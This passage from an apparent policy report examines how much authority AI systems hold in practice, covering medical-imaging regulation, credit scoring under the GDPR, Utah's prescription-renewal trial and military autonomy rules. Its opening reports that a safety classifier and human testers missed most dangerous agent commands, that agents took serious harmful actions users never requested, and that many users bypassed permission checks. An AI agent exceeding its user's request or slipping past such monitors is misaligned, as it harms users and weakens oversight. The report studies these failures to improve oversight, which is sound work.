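Adding the testers' check to the classifier's would have helped little. The testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. Because the two checks tended to miss the same commands, multiplying their miss rates as if the checks were independent would overestimate their combined protection.

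Evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because a model graded the harm and people who choose manual approval may do different work. In the earlier post, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that had exceeded what the user wanted, and Anthropic described auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully. Both posts recommend human review for high-stakes infrastructure, which makes sense only if those reviewers are far more attentive than the testers were.

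### When advice becomes the decision

A model's *effective role* is the role it plays in practice, which may carry more authority than the role it was assigned. Claude Code's permission prompts are meant to leave each risky command to the user. By June 2026, almost half of its active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Users who kept the prompts but approved them without reading gave the agent much the same authority without changing a setting. Disputes over Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, and Michigan's automated system for detecting benefit fraud also concern whether the system had more authority in practice than it was assigned.

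Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice applied this to SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

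The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. The judges worried that a narrower reading would let companies circumvent Article 22. Under that reading, the score would count only as preparation, and the person could not get an explanation from the lender either, because lenders generally do not know how the agency calculated it. This also undermines the lender's check, because an employee who cannot see the basis of a score has little reason to dispute it.

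The test depends on how people use the output. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law site, points out that the score counted as a decision because of the finding about banks' practice. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank and advice at another that weighs it against other evidence. A score ruled to be a decision can still be lawful, because Article 22 allows exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

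Austria's data protection authority applied the ruling in September 2025, in a case where an energy supplier had confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it within about a minute. datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the authority found no human involvement and held that the credit agency KSV1870 had made an automated decision by supplying the score. KSV1870 may no longer score that customer for automated decisions without consent. The authority accepted the supplier's own automated screening as necessary for a contract but reprimanded the supplier for failing to explain the process. The Court of Justice had returned to the subject in February 2025, in a case about the information that people can demand. In that case, a mobile operator had refused a contract worth €10 a month to a customer with a good credit score (*Credit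 reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025).

The legislation itself may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a wider package. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) is a marked-up version of that package, with a passage on whether a company may automate a decision that a person could also take. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital-rights network EDRi judged that the changes to Article 22's structure appeared to have been dropped. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but Parliament had yet to agree its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The passage in the Council's text concerns when full automation is allowed, so it would not obviously change the test for when a score counts as a decision.

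The US government uses a similar idea for its own agencies. The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, classes an AI use as "high-impact" when the output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must then take precautions that include testing before deployment, continued monitoring and human oversight. An output can be a principal basis without being the only one, so having a human make the decision does not by itself take a system out of the category. Unlike Article 22, the memorandum does not give individuals a right against automated decisions.

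Both tests require evidence about reliance, and agreement between people and a model is poor evidence of it. A doctor who agrees with a model 97% of the time may be deferring to it or may have reached the same conclusions independently. Cases in which the doctor would have decided differently without the model are better evidence. An organization can look for them by recording the doctor's judgement before showing the model's output, or by withholding the output in a random sample of cases and comparing those decisions with the rest.

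### Checks that catch more errors

People do not always follow bad advice. In a randomized crossover trial of an AI model for lung pathology, the displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that only 12 of these met its strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they may have got some of those cases wrong without help. The result is still much better than the mammogram experiment would suggest, and it comes from a real model with a low error rate.

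*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes another trial, in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied from a chatbot that prepares patients for specialist appointments. The notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help were statistically indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying in ordinary clinical work. It is weaker evidence about whether doctors catch the chatbot's errors, because a doctor who largely ignores the chatbot would write the same notes.

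A common remedy is a blind first judgement, in which the reviewer decides before seeing the model's output. In Chanda's experiment, this did not stop physicians from abandoning right answers when a citation seemed to support the model. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI helped physicians whether it gave the first opinion or the second. The clearest advantage of a blind first judgement is a record of when the model changed someone's mind. But the reviewer has to do the whole task, which removes most of the time saved, so it suits roles where errors are serious, or a sample of cases in any role.

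In sampled double review, a second person rechecks a random selection of reviewed cases without seeing the first reviewer's decision. This estimates how many errors survive review, but it is slow when errors are rare. If a model is wrong once in a hundred cases, it takes about 10,000 cases to see how reviewers handle 100 errors. Planting 100 errors, as Anthropic's vendor planted dangerous commands, measures the share that reviewers catch much sooner. Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, so an organization still needs some double review to check that they are realistic. It must also remove every planted error before anyone acts on it.

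Limiting how long people review can reduce fatigue, but judging by Anthropic's figures, it probably can't make a weak check effective. Even if short shifts had kept every tester at the early-session rate, the testers would still have approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. A minimum reading time could slow reflexive approval, but it would not help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to judge what they read.

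Asking reviewers fewer and better questions may be more effective. Claude Code users refused 3% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. Some of those rejections surely reflected taste rather than errors. Even so, users applied far more scrutiny when asked about the purpose of the work, which they understood, than when interrupted about each command. An organization could let an automated check handle routine steps and keep its reviewers for plans, irreversible actions and cases that the check cannot settle. It could then plant errors among the items they review to find out whether they catch them.

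## Triage and diagnosis in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears medical software for an *intended use*, the purpose its maker tested it for and the agency allowed. For software that reads scans, the intended use is close to a role. Two products may find the same bleeding in the same head scans, but the FDA regulates them separately if one moves those scans up the radiologist's queue and the other marks where the blood is.

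### Four roles for software that reads scans

In 2020 the FDA eased its rules for detection software, which marks suspicious areas on an image. A commenter asked whether the change would also cover software that measures a patient's risk of disease or suggests an order for reading scans. The FDA replied in the Federal Register (2020) that it would not. It thought a measure of risk probably belonged under the rule for diagnosis, and a suggested reading order under the rule for triage. A fourth rule covers software that both detects and diagnoses. The FDA classified such software in 2018 but did not add the rule to the federal code until June 2025, in its *Classification of the Radiological Computer-Assisted Detection and Diagnosis Software* (2025).

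| Role and rule (21 CFR) | What the output may do | Who reads the image | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage and notification (892.2080) | Alert named clinicians to an urgent scan, without marking anything on it | A clinician reads every scan as usual | Accuracy of the software alone, and effective triage, such as faster review |
| Detection (892.2070) | Mark areas that may be abnormal, without triaging or recommending a diagnosis | A radiologist still reviews the image | Readers perform better with the software; accuracy of the software alone |
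| Diagnosis of lesions suspicious for cancer (892.2060) | Characterize a lesion, for example with a score | The clinician diagnoses and decides on treatment | Readers perform better with the software; accuracy of the software alone |
| Detection and diagnosis (892.2090) | Find, locate and characterize fractures, lesions and other findings | The clinician diagnoses and decides on treatment | Readers detect and diagnose better with the software; accuracy of the software alone |

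All four types are in class II, the middle of the FDA's three risk classes. Makers normally need a 510(k) clearance, for which they show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The roles therefore differ in the limit on the output and the evidence that the FDA asks for, rather than in risk class.

A reader study, in which clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the software, is the usual way to show that the software improves their reading. Triage software doesn't need one because, in theory, the radiologist will read the scan exactly as before, only sooner. According to *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a chapter from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, makers mainly test triage software by itself, measuring its accuracy and the time it takes to send an alert. But the rule's example of effective triage is a shorter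 time until someone reviews the scan, which depends on whether anyone is free to respond as well as on how fast the alert is sent.

CuraRad-ICH, which checks CT scans of the head for acute bleeding, is a typical triage product. The FDA cleared it in April 2020, and Innolitics' *CuraRad-ICH* reproduces the public file. The maker, CuraCloud, ran the software on 388 past scans, 213 of which showed bleeding, from 296 US imaging facilities. It flagged 90.6% of the scans with bleeding (*sensitivity*) and left 93.1% of the others unflagged (*specificity*). Processing took 43 seconds on average and about five minutes at most. The file reports no reader study.

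The software gives a yes or no for the whole scan, and CuraCloud states that nobody should use it to rule out bleeding. Its alarms are less reliable when bleeding is rare. If 15% of scans show bleeding, 70% of alarms are correct, but this falls to about 12% if only 1% of scans show it.

### When a missed flag is cheap

Triage errors can hurt patients even though a radiologist reads every scan. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) lists two ways this can happen. A patient may get late or incorrect care if the software fails to flag an urgent scan, and other patients may have to wait longer when it does flag a scan.

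Suppose 20 head scans are waiting and each takes six minutes to read. If they are read in order of arrival, a scan waits 57 minutes on average. If the software flags four of them to be read first, roughly the share CuraRad-ICH would flag if 15% of patients had a bleed, the flagged scans wait nine minutes on average and the rest wait 69. The average wait is therefore 48 minutes shorter for a patient whose bleed the software catches and 12 minutes longer for one whose bleed it misses. With a sensitivity of 90.6%, the average wait for a patient with a bleed falls from 57 minutes to about 15.

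Under these assumptions, the claim that errors do little harm holds up well, but only if the radiologist works through the whole queue without a break. Suppose the hospital, reassured by the software, leaves unflagged night scans until the morning. Once the missed patients wait about 7.7 hours longer than they would have without the software, it no longer shortens the average wait for patients with a bleed. Comparing average waits is also generous to the software, because saving 48 minutes for each of nine patients may not make up for leaving the tenth with an untreated bleed all night.

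If nobody reads the unflagged scans, the software becomes a diagnostic device that rules out bleeding. At the same 15% miss rate, it would miss about 14 bleeds in every 1,000 scans, and no one would be able to notice. The model, its accuracy and its cut-off would be the same as when a miss meant a 12-minute delay.

The FDA's rule requires that triage software never remove a case from the queue and that the usual reading remain the default for every patient. But the rule covers only the software, so it doesn't set how many radiologists a hospital employs at night or how long an unflagged scan may wait. Testing the software alone also can't show whether radiologists read unflagged scans less carefully, a form of automation bias. A hospital can check for both problems by tracking how long unflagged scans wait and how often a second reading finds bleeding that the first missed.

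Triage products that look for many conditions put more strain on the queue because each detector can add false alarms. *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (Hall, November 2026) reported the clearance of a2z-Omni-Triage, whose nine findings range from bowel perforation to a fractured tailbone. If each of nine detectors wrongly flagged 7% of scans, about the rate for CuraRad-ICH, and their false alarms were independent, nearly half of the patients with none of the nine conditions would be flagged, which is too many for a radiologist to prioritize. Real products may have lower false-alarm rates, and their errors probably overlap, but nine detectors that are each acceptable alone may not make an acceptable triage system.

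### A device that diagnoses alone

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the images. Retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph both eyes, and the software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to analyze, it gives no result.

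Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten primary care sites. Clinic staff with standardized training took the photographs that the software analysed. A specialist reading centre judged the same patients from more extensive photographs and retinal scans, so the software was compared against a diagnosis based on more information than it had. The trial had set minimum targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The software achieved 87.2% and 90.7%, and produced a result for 96.1% of patients.

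IDx-DR scored lower than CuraRad-ICH on both measures, yet it may act alone while CuraRad-ICH may only reorder a queue. The FDA therefore does not grant autonomy in order of accuracy. The percentages come from different diseases and kinds of test, so they cannot be used to judge which software is better.

The cost of error explains much of the difference. About 24% of the trial's participants had more than mild retinopathy. At that rate, the software would miss about 30 cases per 1,000 patients and needlessly refer about 71 people. A needless referral leads to an unnecessary eye examination. A patient whose retinopathy is missed usually waits a year for the next test, but the disease tends to develop over years, whereas a missed brain bleed can kill within hours. Many people with diabetes also skip their yearly eye examination, so the alternative to the software is often no examination at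 all.

Repeating the test every year offers less protection than it seems to. Two tests in a row would miss under 2% of cases if misses were independent, but the software may well make the same mistake twice on the same eye. The trial tested each patient only once, so it could not measure how often that happens.

IDx-DR also had to meet a higher standard of evidence. CuraCloud used stored scans, whereas the retinopathy trial recruited patients in advance and tested the whole procedure in the setting where the device would be used, with the kind of staff who would operate it. Testing the whole procedure matters more for a device that acts alone, because no radiologist is there to catch a badly taken photograph.

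### Crossing the role with the condition

In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, proposed a framework that sorts medical software into four risk categories. The category depends on the significance of the software's information and the seriousness of the patient's condition. Category I has the least potential impact on patients and category IV the greatest.

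| Patient's condition | Treat or diagnose | Drive clinical management | Inform clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

"Driving" management includes triage and aids to diagnosis, while "informing" it means offering options or background. Triage for brain bleeding drives the management of a critical condition, so it is in category III. A device that diagnoses retinopathy by itself has a more powerful role, but it is also in category III because the condition is serious without being immediately life-threatening. A modest role in an emergency can therefore matter as much as an independent role in slower disease, which a scale of autonomy alone would not show.

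The matrix is also coarse. All four of the FDA's roles for reading scans would probably fall in the middle column, so it would not distinguish a flag on a queue from a cancer score. It has only one entry for each combination, so it does not rate false positives and false negatives separately. It also depends on the maker's description of the role being accurate. If a hospital stops reading unflagged scans, the software's role moves one column to the left, even if no one reclassifies it.

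### One score that sets the readers and marks the findings

European screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could decide which mammograms need two readers. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, and those scoring 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The radiologists also saw the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on higher-scoring images. One model therefore had a triage role, which set the number of readers, and a detection role, which influenced what those readers saw.

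The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in equal numbers to the AI and control groups. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, whose headline gets the interval-cancer result backwards, reports the earlier findings. Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers than those in the control group (338 against 262) with 44% fewer readings (61,248 against 109,692) and no increase in false positives.

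Those results left open whether the software was causing radiologists to miss cancers that a second reader would have caught. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) addresses this by counting *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose between rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 cancers) and 1.76 in the control group (93 cancers), according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

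ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the interval-cancer result as a 12% reduction. The trial can't establish that. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. What it does establish is that the AI procedure was not worse by more than the 20% margin set in advance, and this was the question the trial set out to answer.

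Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the others may have been caught unusually early, which would be a benefit, while some may never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Later screening rounds should help to distinguish the two.

MASAI supports this division of work between one model and its readers, but not every similar change. The summary from epocrates, a medical reference service, suggests that single reading with AI may be able to replace double reading, but in the trial the highest-scoring mammograms still had two readers. The trial also doesn't show how much of the gain came from triage and how much from the marks, because every woman in the AI group got both. Most importantly, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. If a programme left low-scoring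 mammograms unread, a triage error would mean a missed cancer instead of a lost second opinion, and MASAI did not test that role.

### The attempt to skip a new review for each role

A company with FDA clearance for one AI product that reads scans must normally apply again for the next. In October 2025 the Australian company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to relax this requirement, under docket FDA-2025-P-5560. The proposal would have let a maker with one earlier clearance launch further products without a new 510(k) if it trained users and monitored performance (Federal Register, 2025). A maker of triage software would have needed an earlier triage clearance. A clearance for software that detects, diagnoses or does both would have qualified a maker for all three types.

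There is a reasonable case for shifting effort from review before sale to monitoring afterwards. Review before sale often relies on stored images, so a product can pass and still do badly at a particular hospital. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the petition but agrees that many practices find that AI doesn't work as expected on their own patients. It also complains that the present rules often prevent useful updates. If hospital use tests a product better than the initial review does, a company that pays for good monitoring might protect patients better than one that only passes the review.

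RSNA objected that the monitoring doesn't yet exist on the scale required. It warned that radiology AI often fails silently, through a missed finding or a case left too low in the queue, and that each new intended use brings its own kinds of failure, so success with mammograms is little evidence of success with lung nodules. The American College of Radiology (2026) wanted a much narrower exemption but did not flatly oppose one. To qualify, a maker would have needed an earlier clearance for the same role and the same kind of imaging, and a clearance for a narrow model would not have covered a general-purpose one unless the two did similar tasks. The college also pointed out that hospitals would have to check products without being paid for it, and that small practices often can't do this work.

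The mammogram experiment described earlier showed that even experts can follow bad advice, and a test of the software alone can't detect this. That is a reason to doubt the college's suggestion that the FDA could rely more on such tests, and less on reader studies, if only qualified doctors may use these products. A better argument for dropping reader studies would be evidence that standalone test results predict how well doctors perform with the software.

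The FDA refused the petition on April 1, 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that most of the more than 45 comments had opposed it. The FDA rejected the idea that experience in one role carries over to another. Testing software that finds suspicious areas takes different methods from testing software that scores an area the doctor has already picked out. The agency also reported that over several years it had put every application for one type of product on hold before clearing it, each time partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of these makers had earlier clearances. This is good evidence that experienced companies still submit inadequate tests, but weaker evidence that patients would have been harmed, since a company can fix some of those problems by supplying a missing analysis.

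The main disagreement was over whether radiologists would notice the software's errors. The FDA is more willing to exempt a device if users will readily notice a harmful change before it hurts anyone, and the petition argued that radiologists would, because they look at the images themselves. The FDA answered that a doctor often can't know whether the software is right. With a suspicious mammogram, finding out may take a biopsy. The agency had been less worried about this in 2020, when it declined to require monitoring of detection software after sale, partly because it had received no reports of problems with it in ten years. The lack of reports may mean little, because a radiologist who disagrees with the software usually just writes the report without telling the FDA, according to the American College of Radiology's letter.

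The FDA steered companies towards agreeing on change plans in advance, which let them update a cleared product without a new application. Companies are also giving their software larger roles. In September 2026, DeepHealth obtained clearance for detection software built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Aidoc, which already sells triage software, received the FDA's "breakthrough" designation for a product that drafts the text of chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). In November 2026, Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its own drafting software in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

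A breakthrough designation speeds up the FDA's work with a company but does not permit it to sell the product. Still, drafting is a bigger step than flagging, even though the radiologist signs in both cases. A flag leaves the radiologist to interpret the scan, while a draft supplies an interpretation that the radiologist has to correct, so safety depends much more on how many errors the radiologist catches.

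### Renewing prescriptions without a doctor

Utah has authorized an AI system to renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions, a role that goes further than drafting. The state and the start-up Doctronic announced the system's trial in January 2026, and the state waived some of its usual rules to allow it. The system asks patients about their health, then either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. The trial began with about 190 common drugs. It excludes injectable drugs and controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers and stimulants for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

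Renewal is a narrower job than prescribing, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it. If the system refuses a suitable renewal, the patient has to see a doctor and may run out of medicine. If it grants an unsuitable one, the patient keeps taking a drug that may now interact with another or harm a failing kidney. Referring doubtful cases to a doctor is fairly low-risk, provided that one is available before the medicine runs out.

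Excluding controlled drugs is easy to enforce and removes some of the renewals that could do the most harm. But the law controls drugs mainly because people may misuse them, rather than because a mistaken renewal would be dangerous. Blood thinners are not controlled substances, yet an unsuitable dose can cause fatal bleeding. Basing the list on the harm an error could do would mean considering each drug's margin of safety and whether the patient needs recent blood tests.

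In Utah, doctors review an AI system's first 250 prescription renewals in each class of drug, after which the system may act alone in that class. If all 250 are correct, the state can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1.2%. That may be enough for drugs where an error means a wasted appointment, but it would still allow up to 120 errors in 10,000 renewals of drugs where an error could put someone in hospital.

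Doctronic also reported that its system's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. That result is about a different role, because urgent care starts with a new complaint, while a safe renewal depends on noticing what has changed since the last prescription. The reviewed renewals are better evidence for the authorization, even though each class has only half as many cases as the urgent care study.

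### When the patient is the only check

Chatbots that tell people how urgently to seek care also perform triage. If a chatbot tells someone with an emergency to wait, that person may stay at home without any clinician learning of the case. In radiology, by contrast, a scan that the software fails to flag stays in the queue, and a radiologist still reads it.

Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested the health version of OpenAI's chatbot soon after its launch. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each in 16 variations, for 960 responses. In 52% of the emergencies, the chatbot recommended less urgent care than the clinicians considered necessary. It recognized classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but it told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up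 of acid in the blood, or with impending respiratory failure to be assessed within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, it was more likely to change its advice, mostly towards less urgent care, when a friend or relative in the case played down the symptoms.

The researchers chose the cases to probe the system's limits, so the 52% does not estimate how often real users get dangerous advice. Newer models may also do better. But the pattern matters for this role, because people with an obvious stroke are the least likely to need a chatbot's opinion, and triage advice is useful largely for emergencies that patients do not recognize themselves.

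A better model may not be enough if people describe their symptoms badly or misread the answer. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Working alone from the full scenario, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than a control group that could use any source.

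The models in that study date from 2024, and current ones may ask better questions. But a developer who tested only the models would have concluded that they nearly always recognized the problem. In this role the patient supplies the input, checks the output and decides whether to act on it, so an evaluation has to include patients.

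## Reconnaissance and strike in the armed forces

Medical software needs permission from a regulator outside the hospital, whereas armed forces mostly authorize their own systems, often in secret, and the people a mistaken strike kills have no part in the decision. Armed forces still face a similar choice about how much autonomy to give a model in each role. A model that picks out vehicles in drone footage can also rank them as targets, and it could help steer the weapon that destroys them.

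Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that debates about "military AI" wrongly lump such jobs together. They distinguish between AI for decision support, AI in weapons, and AI for logistics and office work. Decision support includes processing intelligence and nominating targets. In weapons, AI may guide a munition over the last stretch after it loses contact with its operator, run a whole engagement without a person, or coordinate a swarm. A criticism of one use may not apply to another. For example, the worry that officers approve a computer's suggestions too readily is irrelevant to a weapon that acts without human approval.

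Wood and colleagues classify systems and set aside how armies deploy them, although they acknowledge that context usually matters more to whether a use is permissible. Their own example of MetaConstellation, a platform from the US software company Palantir, shows why context matters. Palantir claims that the platform combines data from satellites, radar and social media, and alerts users when conditions they have set are met. An alert might lead an analyst to request another image, or it might start preparations for a strike. A false alert would waste a few minutes in the first case but could kill people in the second.

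### From sensing to strike

Armed forces name the steps differently, but a target usually passes through something like these six.

| Step | What can go wrong | Can it be undone? | Who can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The system reports a vehicle that isn't there, or misses one that is | Usually, by looking again, unless the missed vehicle attacks first | Analysts and other sensors, though few people check where nothing was reported |
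| Identify | It labels a civilian lorry as an army one, or the reverse | Yes, until someone acts on the label | Analysts with independent information |
| Nominate | It puts a civilian building on the target list, or leaves off a missile launcher | Yes, but an entry can stay on the list after the facts change | Targeting staff and military lawyers |
| Approve | A commander authorizes a mistaken strike, or refuses a necessary one | Until release, and with some weapons until shortly before impact | The commander, legal advisers and the operator |
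| Engage | The weapon hits the wrong object, or the right one as civilians arrive | No | An operator who can still abort |
| Assess | The system reports a surviving target as destroyed, or misses civilian deaths | The report can be corrected, but not a second strike based on it | Analysts, investigators and people on the ground |

A mistake becomes irreversible only when the weapon strikes, but it often becomes harder to notice well before then. An analyst who labels a lorry has the images, while the commander who approves the strike may have less time and only the label, a map and a recommendation.

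Errors in the last step are easy to overlook because the strike is over. But if the assessment misses civilian deaths, the force learns nothing from the mistake, and its records make the earlier steps look more accurate than they were. Any later decision to give the system more autonomy would then rest on overstated accuracy.

### How Directive 3000.09 grades weapons

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It grades a weapon by who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may find and identify possible targets, suggest them to the operator and time the shot. An *autonomous* weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. An *operator-supervised*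 weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Semi-autonomous weapons are close to level five (approval) on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, and operator-supervised weapons are close to level six (veto).

A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so an operator cannot select every tank of one model and call the weapon semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a harder case. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may search for the tanks one by one. If it may, the operator has selected little more than a type of vehicle and a search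 area.

All these weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define the phrase. According to Just Security, the United States explained in 2016 that it deliberately left the phrase vague because the right level varies with the situation. The phrase does not require a person to approve every shot. A commander can also exercise judgment beforehand by deciding where, when and against what to activate the weapon.

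Other requirements make the phrase more specific. A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request input from the operator. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. Flexibility is reasonable, since intercepting a missile and hunting a person in a city call for different checks. But the standard states no minimum, so it is hard to show that anyone has breached it.

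Autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research. A weapon needs a new review if there is a substantial change in its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings, or in the enemy's expected countermeasures. This resembles the FDA's treatment of intended use, except that the Pentagon reviews its own weapons.

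Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force

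These weapons may only target equipment, except for the semi-autonomous ones. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for other weapons. The directive's separate rules on human judgment, testing and the law of war still apply after a waiver.

### When holding fire is the mistake

The exemptions for defensive weapons make sense because waiting can be deadly. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 24 kilometres in 80 seconds, and a crew facing several at once cannot consider each in turn. Under the directive, the mission explicitly counts as well as the risk. The directive aims to reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level, and it rejects never firing as a way to minimize risk.

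Two disasters in the Persian Gulf illustrate both kinds of error. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark, whose crew did not defend it in time, and 37 sailors died. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. People made the decision to fire after members of the crew reported that the airliner was descending, although the ship's computers had correctly recorded it climbing.

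The formula for unequal errors gives a rough idea of how sure a crew should be before firing. If a wrong shot would kill 290 people, a missed attack would kill 37 and nothing else mattered, the crew should fire only if the chance of an attack was above 290/327, or 89%. If no aircraft with people on board could be nearby, a wrong shot would waste only an interceptor, and the crew should fire even when an attack was much less likely. It may therefore be reasonable to let the same defensive system act alone in an empty stretch of ocean but not beneath an airline route.

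Time pressure is a weaker reason to skip checks in many offensive strikes. A headquarters or a warehouse will usually still be there tomorrow, so waiting a day for a new photograph does little harm. A mobile launcher may fire or move within minutes, so refusing to engage it can get people killed. Anyone who wants to skip a check because of time pressure should be able to explain what will happen if the strike is delayed.

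### Permission and capability

Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones show that a weapon's grade can depend on what its owner allows it to do. Linked to the company's Lattice software, they can recognize and track targets and coordinate attacks as a group. Just Security describes them as able to carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed the Altius with an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. But in a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said the operator still decides whether to attack each target the drone finds. In the directive's terms, the drones seem to have operated as semi-autonomous weapons, although they could be autonomous.

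The evidence for this is the company's marketing and one interview, so it may not describe every version or every customer's practice. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do and a semi-autonomous one by what it is *intended* to do, so the Altius could meet both definitions. The exemption from senior review also depends on what the weapon is intended to do. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that would take it outside the exemption.

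A limit that exists only as policy is easier to remove than one built into the hardware. The pressure to remove it is greatest when the enemy jams the radio link, because an operator who cannot see the target cannot approve the strike and must either abandon the attack or let the drone finish it. Just Security reports that Russia responded to this problem with the V2U, an attack drone that Ukrainian intelligence says can choose and hit targets without contact with an operator.

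Makers and observers can also disagree about the grade of autonomy a weapon had in use. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to their operators. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says an operator is meant to carry out precision strikes. An observer on the ground can't tell from the explosion whether an operator carried out the strike, so settling the matter requires the drone's records.

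Full autonomy does not require an advanced model. Since the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars without human help. Its task is narrow, and it can locate radars by the signals they emit. A much more capable general-purpose model might be a worse choice for that task, and it would have to make far harder judgments if someone used it to tell fighters from civilians.

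### Errors that begin in reconnaissance

Reconnaissance is a low-stakes role only as long as its labels do no more than prompt someone to look again. A wrong label hurts nobody by itself, but it can lead to harm when later steps rely on it instead of checking it.

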